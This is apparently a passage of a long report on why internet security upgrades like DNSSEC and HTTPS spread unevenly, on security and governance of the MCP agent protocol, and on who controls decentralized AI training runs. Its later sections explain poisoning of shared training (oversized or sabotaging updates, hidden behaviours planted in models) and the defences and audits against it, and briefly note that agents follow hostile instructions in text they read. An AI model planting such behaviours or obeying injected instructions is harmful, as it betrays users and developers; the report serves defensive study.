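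DNSSEC protects an earlier step, in which a resolver finds the site's address. It lets the resolver detect a forged answer but does not hide anything. Suppose a resolver looks up www.example.com. It already has the DNS root's public key. The root signs a short fingerprint of .com's key, .com signs a fingerprint of example.com's key, and example.com signs the address. The resolver checks each signature, and a forger without the private keys cannot complete the chain. If .com has no fingerprint for example.com, the resolver accepts an unsigned answer, as it would without DNSSEC. *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) points out that DNSSEC does not protect the connection between the resolver and the user's device, and that devices often leave the checking to the resolver.

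If the owner of myetherwallet.com had signed the domain's DNS records before the 2018 theft, resolvers that checked signatures would have rejected the false address, and their users would not have reached the fake site.

### Two adoption curves

The IETF published HTTPS as a standard in 2000. For years, websites used it mainly on payment pages, where the card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all.

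HTTPS's share of page visits in Chrome rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020 and has changed little since, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Many of the remaining visits are to pages on private networks. The settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1, for example, can't easily get a certificate, because many networks use the same address and nobody can prove they own it. Leaving out private pages raises the HTTPS share on Linux from 84 to nearly 97 percent. In Firefox, the share is lower worldwide, at about 80 percent, but close to 95 percent in the United States, according to ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt.

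DNSSEC has no single adoption figure, because signing a name and checking signatures are decisions for different people.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Top-level domains with a signed link from the root (2023) | 92% |
| Users whose resolvers check signatures (2025) | 36% |
| Domain names with a complete chain of signatures (2025) | 7–8% |
| .com names with signatures (2023) | 4.3% |
| DNS queries that ask about a signed name (2025) | 3% |

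The 2023 figures come from CircleID. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) gives the 36 percent for checking and puts complete chains at 7 percent. Jantzen and Thomassen's *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (2025) puts them at 8 percent. The share of queries comes from Huston's *Some DNSSEC Measurements* (2025), which used data from Cloudflare's public resolver.

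An internet provider can start or stop checking signatures for all its customers at once. About 95 percent of Comcast's customers in the United States have their signatures checked. Huston lists Altibox in Norway and Telkom Internet in South Africa among the networks that turned checking off, which left 4 and 7 percent of their customers covered. But a resolver can only check a domain name if its owner has signed it.

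Signing a top-level domain doesn't sign the names under it either. Pakistan's .pk is now signed, but CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that a scan of 158,561 names in October 2026 found only one with a complete chain. The owners of another 1,230 had signed their names, but .pk had no fingerprints of their keys, so the signatures protected nobody.

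### What moved HTTPS

Certificates used to cost money, and installing one was hard even for experts. Let's Encrypt, which issued its first certificate in September 2015, made them free and automated the whole process. A program on the web server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the domain name by publishing a value chosen by Let's Encrypt, installs the certificate, and renews it before it expires. Most browsers accepted these certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an established certificate authority, vouched for Let's Encrypt.

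Let's Encrypt had issued a million certificates by March 2016 and a billion by 2020. Some of the growth came from companies such as Squarespace and Shopify, which built the service into their products so shop owners did not have to think about certificates. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt was serving more than 700 million websites by late 2025.

Browsers pushed sites to get certificates. Chrome began to label plain HTTP pages "Not Secure", which could put off a site's customers. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, admit that the label had serious limits, because many people didn't notice it and it appeared only after the browser had made the unsafe connection. In October 2026, Google completed a change that makes Chrome ask permission before connecting over plain HTTP. In a trial of the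 new warning, the typical user saw fewer than one a week. In 2015, when more than half of page visits used plain HTTP, the same warning would have interrupted people constantly, and many would probably have learned to ignore it or changed browsers.

The US government also required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Because this deadline overlapped with the arrival of free certificates and the browser labels, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the spread of encryption. Aas claims that Let's Encrypt played a leading role, but not that it deserves all the credit. Sources also disagree about how common encryption was when Let's Encrypt began. Aas says 39 percent of page loads used it, while ISRG's history of the project puts the worldwide share below 30 percent.

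In the adoption game, free certificates lowered the cost (c), and browser labels put pressure on sites without HTTPS. HTTPS also had an advantage from the start because every major browser could already check certificates. A site that installed one protected its visitors the same day, whatever other sites did.

### Why DNSSEC did not follow

A domain owner who adopts DNSSEC protects only users whose resolvers check signatures, about a third of all users. Even for them, the added benefit may be small. Huston observes that the popular names without signatures all have web certificates, which already make it hard to impersonate a site. Certificates don't fully replace DNSSEC, because the authorities that issue them usually rely on DNS to check who controls a name. But this dependence gives owners less reason to act than a browser label that every customer can see, and browsers don't label unsigned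 names.

DNSSEC also creates a new way to go offline. Suppose the owner of example.com replaces its key but forgets to update the fingerprint at .com. Every resolver that checks signatures now rejects the domain's answers, so its website and email disappear for about a third of users. Correcting the fingerprint may not end the outage immediately, because resolvers keep the old one for a set time, which may be a day. By comparison, an expired web certificate usually produces a warning that visitors can click past, and a new certificate works immediately. When a ROA expires, routers usually keep accepting the route.

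Huston concludes that the operators of heavily used names fear such outages more than forged answers. Internet providers that check for forgeries have a similar problem. If a site's owner makes a mistake, the site fails only for these providers' customers, who may well blame their provider.

The task that causes these mistakes is often manual. The owner may have to copy a fingerprint from one company's website to another's, and again whenever the key changes. Registries for several country-code domains, including Switzerland's .ch and Sweden's .se, have automated this. The company that runs the domain's DNS service publishes the new fingerprint and signs it with the old key, and the registry finds and installs it. Registries for generic domains such as .com need ICANN's approval to do the same. That requirement covers a large part of DNS, since .com alone has 159.4 million names, or 42 percent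 of the world's total, according to APNIC.

*Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*, by Sheng and Thomassen, sets out common practice for this automation. The IETF published it in July 2026. APNIC explains that a registry should check that a new fingerprint won't break the domain before installing it. The registry should also tell resolvers to keep the new record for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so the owner can quickly undo a mistake. If ICANN approves, DNSSEC will have something close to what Let's Encrypt gave the web about eleven years earlier.

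Other security upgrades probably did not stall for lack of a mandate. In 2008 the White House Office of Management and Budget ordered US agencies to sign their .gov domain names, but few owners of other domains did the same.

Supporters of DNSSEC think its reputation is worse than it deserves. CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026), which more than 60 people in the industry endorsed, attributes much of the distrust to a critical essay from 2015 and a widely shared list of outages going back to 2009. The list does not show how often signed domains fail, and DNSSEC's tools have improved since many of those outages. But a domain owner who expects little benefit from signing may refuse even a small risk of an outage.

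### Changing the web's keys in fifteen weeks

On December 3, 2026, Google announced a much faster change. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, a common type. Visitors to a site that still depends on one of these keys will see a full-page warning.

The US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to replace their cryptography faster because AI companies had reported discoveries that weaken some systems in use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the wording that P-256 and other keys of that size are broken or much weaker than experts thought. Neither the agency nor Google has published what is wrong with them.

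About a quarter of the web's certificates come from authorities with such keys. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) gives three reasons why the web can still meet the deadline. Each browser maker decides which authorities to trust, so it can set a date. Most certificates last only 90 days and renew automatically, so more than 99 percent of the affected ones will expire before the deadline. Browsers also already accept other types of key, so they don't have to be updated first.

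US telephone companies, which sign caller ID with P-256 keys, have a regulator that could set a date for switching to another type of signature. But a company cannot switch until the others can check the new signatures, and some of the system's main keys are valid until 2035 or later. DNSSEC is also moving slowly. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) notes that many domains sign with P-256, while the root uses a different type of signature. Under a plan that predates the warning, the root's operators will create its first P-256 key on April 30, 2027, six weeks after Chrome's deadline.

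### The argument that MCP is building up a security debt

Bucknall and colleagues draw on HTTPS, DNSSEC, RPKI and the newer address format IPv6. Each existed long before most people used it, and IPv6 still serves only about half of internet users 28 years after the IETF standardized it. They argue that security is harder to add once a protocol is popular. New versions have to work with old software, which can leave old weaknesses in place. Operators who are used to a cheap, insecure version may refuse to pay for a better one, even if they would have paid had it been the only choice. The first operators to change also often gain little from it.

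MCP could reach this stage sooner than the internet did, since it had more than 70,000 potential servers after about 15 months. Its specification leaves much of the protection to others. Under the specification, users must understand and agree to all access to their data, and the project has postponed features such as code scanning for its official server directory.

Bucknall and colleagues' first example of old software holding back a fix concerns how an agent program gets permission to use a protected server. The program has to identify itself and give the server an address for the reply. In March 2025, MCP's developers added an optional method called Dynamic Client Registration, in which the program registers itself with each server it connects to. Many people who built servers lacked the expertise to set this up safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, which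 found a flaw in the registration method at 96.6 percent of the internet access-control servers it tested. Some of the flaws let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access.

In November 2025, MCP's developers switched to a method in which a program publishes its details at a web address where any server can look them up. They kept the old method as a fallback so that existing programs and servers would keep working together.

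The 96.6 percent applies only to the kind of server that Zhou and colleagues tested, and many of the 70,000 may not control access in this way. It is also better evidence of a design that was too hard to use than of a debt that had grown over time, since the method was new to MCP and the developers replaced it as the preferred method after only eight months. But they kept the old method as a fallback, which does support the argument. HTTPS also existed alongside plain HTTP for many years, and sites dropped HTTP only when browsers began to penalize them for keeping it. It is unclear how many MCP servers still need the old method, or whether anyone plans to end it.

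In April 2026, OX Security started a dispute about MCP servers that run on a user's computer. An agent program starts such a server with a command stored in the program's settings. MCP's official development kits pass the command to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can change the settings may be able to run harmful code. One proposed fix would have let programs start only verified servers whose developers had published a description in a standard format.

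Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol relies on the settings being trustworthy, and the developer of each agent program is responsible for protecting them. This position is reasonable if only the computer's owner can edit the settings, because an intruder who can change files on the computer can usually do plenty of other damage. It is weaker if the settings come from a downloaded project, or if an agent that reads strangers' text can change them.

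The fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published a description and the agent programs could read it. Each new server therefore makes the change harder, as Bucknall and colleagues predict. But Anthropic defended the design by saying who was responsible for the settings, so the episode doesn't show that the difficulty of the fix decided the outcome.

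### How far the argument goes

Bucknall and colleagues claim that the conditions for a security deficit exist in MCP. They say they have not shown that it has one, and they call for studies to find out. Such a study could measure how long servers keep using a method after a better one appears, and whether that time grows as MCP spreads.

Their suggestions follow the history of HTTPS. Somebody could offer free, automatic checks of MCP servers, the development kits could warn users about unverified servers, and large companies or government agencies could refuse to use them. But deciding what to verify is difficult. A web certificate shows only that a site controls its name, so a phisher can get one for a domain they own. Users of an MCP server need to know whether it will do anything harmful. The unofficial Postmark server would probably have passed a check on any of its first 15 versions,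 so a useful check would have to be repeated for each new version and detect a change that the developer had hidden.

With HTTPS and DNSSEC, engineers had a working solution and had to persuade others to use it. Many weaknesses in AI agents have no such solution yet. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some attacks work because an AI model follows hostile instructions in the text it reads, much as phishing works because people believe a false message. No protocol rule reliably prevents this. People's susceptibility to fraud changes little over time, whereas companies update their models every few months, and an update may make an agent harder or easier to fool.

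Bucknall and colleagues also advise policymakers to expect agent protocols to face at least as much difficulty as the internet did. Their evidence doesn't establish this, and they acknowledge that MCP's concentrated leadership might make security easier to impose. Hurst's three conditions suggest a mixed answer. MCP has people who can change its rules, and the makers of popular agents could refuse to connect to servers that ignore the change. But an installed tool server does not expire after 90 days, and an agent program that supports only the old registration method cannot use the new one until somebody updates it.

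## Who controls AI networks that call themselves decentralized?

Two people are in charge of MCP's rules, and AI training networks that call themselves decentralized also have central points of control. In two open training runs that finished in 2026, outsiders supplied many of the machines, but a central program decided who could join or whose work counted. One of the companies involved has since accused a co-founder of its network of running all of it.

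The more useful questions about this kind of control are who admits components, who judges their work, who stores what they share, who can change the code and who holds the money, since counting owners does not reveal it.

According to Blockworks' *Decentralization on a deadline*, the Decentralization Research Center would ask only whether any person or group can control the network alone. That question has a clear yes-or-no answer, but the five questions also show what the person or group in control can do.

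### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Contributors trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The company Covenant AI ran the project on Bittensor, a network that rewards contributors with cryptocurrency. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own owner and task, and anyone could join Covenant-72B's subnet without approval.

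Each contributor trained a full copy of the model for 20 minutes on its own share of the text. It then compressed its changes by a factor of more than 146 and uploaded them to its own storage account at Cloudflare. A validator, a program that scores contributors' work, chose at most 20 sets of changes. Everyone downloaded the chosen sets, applied their average and began the next round with identical models. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent roughly 94.5 percent of the time training. INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, took 8.3 minutes per exchange.

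Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 32.7 percent for INTELLECT-1 and 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Meta's model did better on several other tests and had trained on nearly twice as much text. Meta's model dates from 2023, so the result puts open training close to what a large company could do almost three years earlier.

Joining was open but expensive. Lidin and colleagues expected each contributor to have at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia GPUs for data centers, although Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* mentions "commodity" hardware. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run. On average about 24 were active at a time, and the validator used the work of about 17 of those in a typical round. With 24 active contributors, the network had roughly 200 GPUs,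 or somewhat more if some contributors brought extra.

A contributor could register freely, but its work affected the model only if the validator chose it. The project also depended on Cloudflare, which could have interrupted the run by closing the storage accounts. The project's developers, not the contributors, set the training plan. They extended the schedule when fewer contributors took part than expected, and later reduced the size of each update because progress had slowed.

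### The split between Covenant AI and Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, a month after the paper on Covenant-72B appeared, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people manage the shared account that approves upgrades to the network. Dare alleged that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he liked. Dare wrote that Bittensor had attracted people by promising that no single entity controlled it, and he called that promise "a lie." The price of Bittensor's currency, TAO, fell 15 percent within two hours.

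Dare and Steeves had collaborated on a 2025 paper about the scoring system that Covenant-72B used. Steeves answered Dare's specific complaints the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the new coins that funded Covenant AI's subnets | He cannot do that. He sold some of his holdings in three subnets that were not running, which changed their funding as any sale would |
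| He took away the company's power to moderate its own channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability |
| He retired the company's infrastructure without agreement | He was not sure what this meant |
| He timed large sales of coins to put pressure on the company | The sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

Steeves did not address the claim that he controlled upgrades. Other subnet owners rejected Dare's account, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. They know the network well, but they also lose money if investors stop trusting it.

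The two men's statements do not settle why Steeves acted, but even Steeves's account shows that a large investor has power over a subnet. Buying and selling coins changes how much funding each subnet receives, so an investor with large holdings can reduce a project's income without any special access to the code. Control over upgrades is a separate matter, and with only three people involved, one of them, or someone they all listen to, might dominate.

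The subnets also depended on Covenant AI. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported that the company had run three subnets and that contributors were trying to revive them after it left. Steeves predicted that these would become the first Bittensor subnets to run "headless", with no company in charge. He also promised a system that would tie a subnet's ownership to how long its team committed to keep its coins, so investors would see well in advance if an owner was preparing to leave.

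Covenant AI had released the finished model under an open license, so the model was not at stake here. Whoever controls a training network controls what it trains next, but may have no control over a model that people have already downloaded.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research, a laboratory that wants models to belong to the people who train them, set out to use much cheaper machines. From May 14 to June 23, 2026, it ran an open project to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor machines took part, most of them with consumer GPUs.

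Agora, the system behind the project, divides the model into seven stages so that no machine needs enough memory for all of it. Text passes through the stages in order, and corrections come back in reverse. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they average 5 percent of their parameters to keep the copies from drifting apart. Agora processed text 63 percent as efficiently as a conventional cluster, and the model learned almost as well as one trained with the same methods on reliable, identical machines.

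A single service called the Authorizer decided which machines could join. It required at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a fast connection, and it could verify that a machine was running unmodified software. It then assigned the machine to a stage and gave it a signed credential. Other machines could check the credential themselves, but it expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a machine by not renewing its credential.

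The Authorizer let no more than about 60 contributors take part at once. People tried to join from 612 internet addresses and got in from 208, usually after waiting several hours. Nearly nine in ten rejected requests came when the run was already full, so the project's size depended on Pluralis's limit as well as on how many people wanted to help.

Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, which is reasonable if they mean that strangers could join by meeting published technical requirements. But a permissionless network can still have an owner who directs it, and Pluralis did most of the directing in this run.

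Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, using 8 for the first and 16 for the last, and had 4 more in each of the five middle stages. These 44 machines were about 40 percent of all those training the model when every contributor place was filled. Contributors sent their parameters for averaging, but only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages.

This also limits one of the project's main claims, that no single party ever possesses the full model. An ordinary contributor held only one stage, but Pluralis ran copies of all seven stages and saved them regularly, so it must have been able to assemble the full model.

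The contributors depended on Pluralis, which could probably have finished training the model without them, though more slowly. Pluralis had trained it alone for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, and when many contributors left at once around step 40,000, training recovered within a few thousand steps. Without Pluralis, the contributors would have had no first stage, no last stage and nobody to calculate the averages. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that "this run was not decentralized".

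An open GPU rental market has less to control because each customer runs a separate job. Nobody has to merge the results or judge whether one customer's work is good enough for the others. Whoever manages the listings and payments can still exclude a GPU owner or a customer. But an excluded customer may be able to rent similar GPUs elsewhere, while a contributor the Authorizer rejected had no other way to join Pluralis-8B.

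### How large these training runs are

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of leading companies' runs. Computation in decentralized projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

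The 2026 runs do not show the gap closing. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and token, so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations (6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion). Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it lists, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, again around 1,000 times as much. Pluralis measured 3.08 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for its run, about 1/16,000 of Grok 4's total. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and companies have probably trained larger models since.

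Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and Pluralis excluded most data-center GPUs to test its system under difficult conditions. Still, both runs fall within or below the range Epoch AI had given for the largest earlier projects.

Epoch AI does not expect internet connections to be the main obstacle to larger training runs. Compressing data and exchanging it between sites less often should allow much larger runs, although both waste some computation. Moving from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the computation by a third, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one data center to reach the same performance.

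The harder problem is persuading enough people to contribute. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract far more hardware. Its network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run larger than Grok 4's. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but it considers them unlikely to reach the scale of the leading companies this decade.

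Decentralized models could still matter for regulation well before then. Rules that rely on finding training runs in large data centers would miss them, and Epoch AI expects that they won't trail the leading models by much as hardware and methods improve.

### Who writes the rules for agents

Agents do not need to join a common training run, so agent protocols have different control points. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies as part of the Linux Foundation. A2A joined in August 2026, so one foundation now looks after both of the protocols introduced at the start.

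Bucknall and colleagues studied the foundation's charter and membership. The foundation has eight platinum members, the most its charter allows: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the technical committee and one to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects. The gold members share one board seat, and members in the two lower tiers have none. During the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

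MCP also has its own leadership within the foundation. Besides the two lead maintainers with lifetime appointments, six core maintainers make technical decisions. All of them work for the eight platinum companies. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to how MCP is governed, and contributors have no procedure for removing them. PyTorch, an AI software project also in the Linux Foundation, has a similar structure, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer.

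The IETF, which standardized BGP and DNSSEC, fills its senior positions differently. Every year it randomly selects ten people from a pool of active participants, who can qualify by attending three of the last five meetings. These ten choose leaders, mostly for two-year terms. Twenty qualified participants can petition for another randomly selected committee, which can remove a leader by a three-fourths vote.

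These procedures have not made everyone equally influential. The IETF treats participants as individuals, but technology companies pay some of them to work on standards full-time, which critics see as corporate capture. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32 to 42 percent of draft standards. Other critics say a confrontational working culture keeps nonprofit organizations out. The random draw gives participants a way to remove bad leaders, but the pool is still mostly people who can afford to attend.

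There is also a case for concentrated control. A small group can keep MCP's design consistent during its rapid growth, and may be able to impose security improvements that a larger group would argue over for years. Anyone who dislikes the results can copy the code and start a rival protocol.

Bucknall and colleagues doubt that this concentration will be temporary, because the three-year veto is the only arrangement with an end date. They also doubt that a rival could succeed, because many of the companies that might support one already back MCP. They worry that the leaders could favor their employers' products, or refuse a security measure that would hurt those employers, and that nobody outside could remove them. They do not claim that anyone has abused this power.

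The maintainers have less power over individual components than Pluralis had, since they cannot switch off anyone's tool server, but the makers of popular agents can refuse to connect to a server. Several of those companies also hold platinum seats, so the same few firms could both write a rule and enforce it.

### Comparison with the internet

The table gives the main answers for each system. For Covenant-72B, they describe the run before the company left Bittensor.

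| System | Who admits components? | Who judges them? | Who stores shared records or data? | Who can change the code or rules? | Who holds the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Registries assign numbers, and neighbors agree to connect | Each network | Each network keeps its own routes; five registries hold most signed records | The IETF writes standards, and operators choose whether to use them | Each network |
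| Naming | Registries and registrars | Registrars, registries and ICANN | The root and the registries | The IETF writes standards, and ICANN sets policy for generic domains | Registrars and registries |
| Email | Anyone can send, but receivers can refuse | Receivers and blocklist operators | Each provider keeps its own mail | The IETF writes standards, and large providers add conditions | Each provider |
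| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware could register | The validator | Cloudflare, in contributors' accounts | Covenant AI for the training, three people for Bittensor upgrades | Bittensor issues coins, and investors influence who gets them |
| Pluralis-8B | The Authorizer | Pluralis's monitoring services, though machines also removed themselves after repeated failures | Pluralis, partly in rented cloud storage | Pluralis | Pluralis paid for its own machines, and contributors apparently volunteered |
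| MCP | Anyone can publish a server | Users and the makers of agents | Each server keeps its own data | Two lead maintainers | The foundation's board controls its budget |

Pluralis-8B was the most centralized of these systems, since one company controlled nearly every aspect of it. More parties shared control of Covenant-72B, but any one of several could have disrupted it. MCP is the closest to routing in how freely people can add components, but authority over its rules is more concentrated than at the IETF.

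Central control can also get security upgrades installed across a network, which internet operators have struggled to do for decades. The IETF published BGPsec but could not make networks install it. Agora's Authorizer can reject machines with outdated software, so Pluralis could require a security fix and exclude anyone who did not install it. If the developers of such networks give up this power, their upgrades may be as slow as the internet's.

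Pluralis wants to give up some of its control. Avraham and colleagues hope eventually to run the protocol with no central coordination. Agora's machines already find one another through a directory they maintain together, and a more compact design could let contributors host the first stage too. But the researchers present the Authorizer as the way to combine open membership with protection against bad participants, and they give no date for replacing it. Pluralis Research's *Agora*, the system's documentation, lists more general defenses against participants who try to disrupt training as future work.

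The documentation also says that Pluralis wants to rely less on data centers so that, if a government canceled cloud contracts at short notice, training could continue more slowly on other people's machines. In the 2026 run, a government could still have stopped most of the work by dealing with one company, but it will no longer be able to do so if Pluralis succeeds.

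## Can an open compute network find and exclude bad contributors?

Pluralis checked machines before they could join its training run. Covenant-72B let anyone with the hardware register, so it had to judge contributors by the work they sent. Such checks can catch people who skip the work or send obviously broken results. They are much weaker against someone who does the work as specified but wants to make the model harmful.

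### What a contributor sends

Each round, a Covenant-72B contributor trained its copy of the model for 30 steps and sent an update, a compressed list of the resulting changes. According to Lidin and colleagues, the software split the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers, kept the 64 largest in each block and rounded each to 2 bits. Recording the position of each change took another 12 bits, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits, at 32 bits a number, to 896. The contributor saved what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes.

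Nobody can tell by looking at an update file whether honest training produced it. A contributor that wants to be paid for training it didn't do can send random numbers or copy someone else's update, since contributors can read each other's storage accounts. It can also pose as several contributors, which is called a Sybil attack, and send the same update under each name. A saboteur may do real training and then send an update meant to ruin the model or give it a hidden behavior.

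Checking a contributor's update by repeating the training and comparing the results takes as much computation as the original work. It would also penalize contributors who improve on the standard method, for example by training on more text in the same time. Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, is designed to reward such improvements, so it scores an update more on its effect on the model than on how the contributor made it.

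### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet's first live test, the training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A validator measures the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, on a random sample of the training text. It then applies one contributor's update at reduced strength and measures the loss again. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the contributor scores 0.002. An update made of random numbers will usually leave the loss unchanged or raise it.

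A copied update lowers the loss as well as the original does, so Gauntlet needs a separate test for copying. Each round, it assigns every contributor a portion of text to train on. Training on a text improves a model's predictions of that text slightly more than its predictions of other text. The validator therefore compares the improvement on the assigned text with the improvement on the random sample, and records +1 if the assigned text improved more and −1 if it did not. An honest contributor that passes eight rounds out of ten averages 0.6. A copier, whose update came from someone else's text, passes about half the time and averages close to zero.

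Loss scores vary a lot from round to round even when a contributor changes nothing, and in the first run the validator had time to test only five contributors per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the five against each other and uses the result to adjust each one's long-term rating, with a method designed for multiplayer games. A contributor's final score is its rating multiplied by its average on the copying test, so a copier ends up near zero however useful its updates look. Updates from the 15 highest-scoring contributors went into the model.

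Contributors may also be tempted to earn a good long-term rating and then switch off their machines. Gauntlet guards against this by running quick checks on a larger group of contributors, which always includes the current top ones. An update must arrive on time and in the right format, and the contributor's copy of the model must be no more than about three steps away from the validator's. Each failure cuts the contributor's average on the copying test by a quarter, so five in a row leave less than 24 percent of it.

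A contributor's payment is proportional to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score in the network. A contributor 10 points above the lowest earns 100 times as much as one that is 1 point above it. Ten of these weaker machines, registered separately, would together earn a tenth as much as the stronger one, so an operator has less reason to pose as several contributors.

### One update fifty times too large

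A single contributor can do serious damage in one round if the network simply averages everyone's updates. Suppose ten contributors send updates of size 1 that all push the model in a useful direction, and an eleventh sends an update of size 50 in the opposite direction. The average is (10 − 50) / 11, or about −3.6, so the model moves backward more than three times as far as it would have moved forward without the eleventh contributor.

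Covenant-72B scaled updates by their median size. If ten honest updates have size 1 and an attacker submits one of size 50 in the opposite direction, the median is 1. The attacker's update shrinks to 1 and the average becomes (10 − 1) / 11, or 0.82, so the attack reduces that round's progress by 18 percent. Scaling the large update to the mean size would work less well, because the attacker's update raises the mean to 5.5 and progress would fall to 0.41. An attacker needs six of the 11 updates to control the median, and with six it could reverse the training without making any of them large.

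*τemplar*, an undated profile on a Bittensor education site, describes a real attack of this kind on the network that later trained Covenant-72B. One Christmas Day, somebody sent updates containing very large values and disrupted the whole network. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem and then strengthened their defenses. But scaling limits only the size of an update, so an update of ordinary size that pushes the model toward a hidden behavior counts as much as any other.

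### How well the scoring works in practice

The Christmas attack is the clearest publicly reported case of sabotage in a live run, and the defenses missed it. Little evidence shows how often such defenses succeed. Lidin and colleagues do not report how many cheats Gauntlet caught while training the 1.2-billion-parameter model, and they acknowledge that it may miss some malicious contributors. The Covenant-72B contributors whose work the validator left out were not necessarily cheating, because the project deliberately kept a few more contributors than it had places for.

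In simulations, Gauntlet gave a higher rating to a contributor that trained on twice as much text and a lower one to a contributor whose model was three steps behind. These tests show that it can recognize effort and mistakes, but not that it can detect sabotage. *SENTINEL* (2026) studied attacks on networks that split a model into stages, as Pluralis did, and looked for unusual values passing between the stages. It caught highly damaging attacks more often than weak ones. This helps against an attacker who wants to stop the training, but one who wants to plant a hidden behavior would prefer to leave the rest of the model working normally, and so may be harder to catch.

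*Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested training in which machines share their answers to problems and learn from each other's. Malicious answers began to affect the other models within 20 rounds. The study also tested two filters. One used the probability that the model itself assigned to each answer, and the other used a second model to judge the answers. The filters stopped all the "domain poisoning" attacks in the study. The same researchers designed both the attacks and the filters, so an attacker who has studied the filters may do better.

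Validators can cheat too. *BT Weight Copier* (2024) analyzes how Bittensor validators can free ride by copying each other's scores instead of testing anything. In the first Gauntlet run, the validator with the most currency at stake supplied the list of top contributors, so the quality of the system depended heavily on that one validator.

### Checking rented computation

A customer who rents GPUs usually specifies exactly what to compute, which makes cheating easier to define. The GPU owner might run a smaller model than the customer paid for, or skip some of the training. Checking everything would double the computation, so most methods check a random sample.

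*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The provider regularly saves the full training state and commits to its records by publishing a short code calculated from them. If it later changes a record, the code no longer matches. The auditor waits until the provider has committed, then chooses steps at random, loads the state saved before each one and repeats the work. If the auditor repeats 10 of 200 steps, the chance of catching at least one bad step is 5 percent if one step is bad, 23 percent if five are and 41 percent if ten are.

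The auditor can also focus on steps where the provider reported unusual results. For two kinds of cheating with the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, this took 49 and 67 percent less time than equally reliable random sampling. But skipped steps usually looked normal, and looking for them this way took 38 percent longer. Xia and colleagues also set the size of each audit knowing where they had planted the cheating, which a real auditor would not know.

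Large services are not necessarily harder to audit. According to *IMMACULATE* (2026), the number of checks needed to catch a cheating provider depends on how often it cheats, not on how many requests it handles. If a provider cheats on a tenth of requests and each check has only a 1 percent chance of recognizing a false answer, about 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching the provider. That is a tiny share of the billions of requests a large service may handle in a day.

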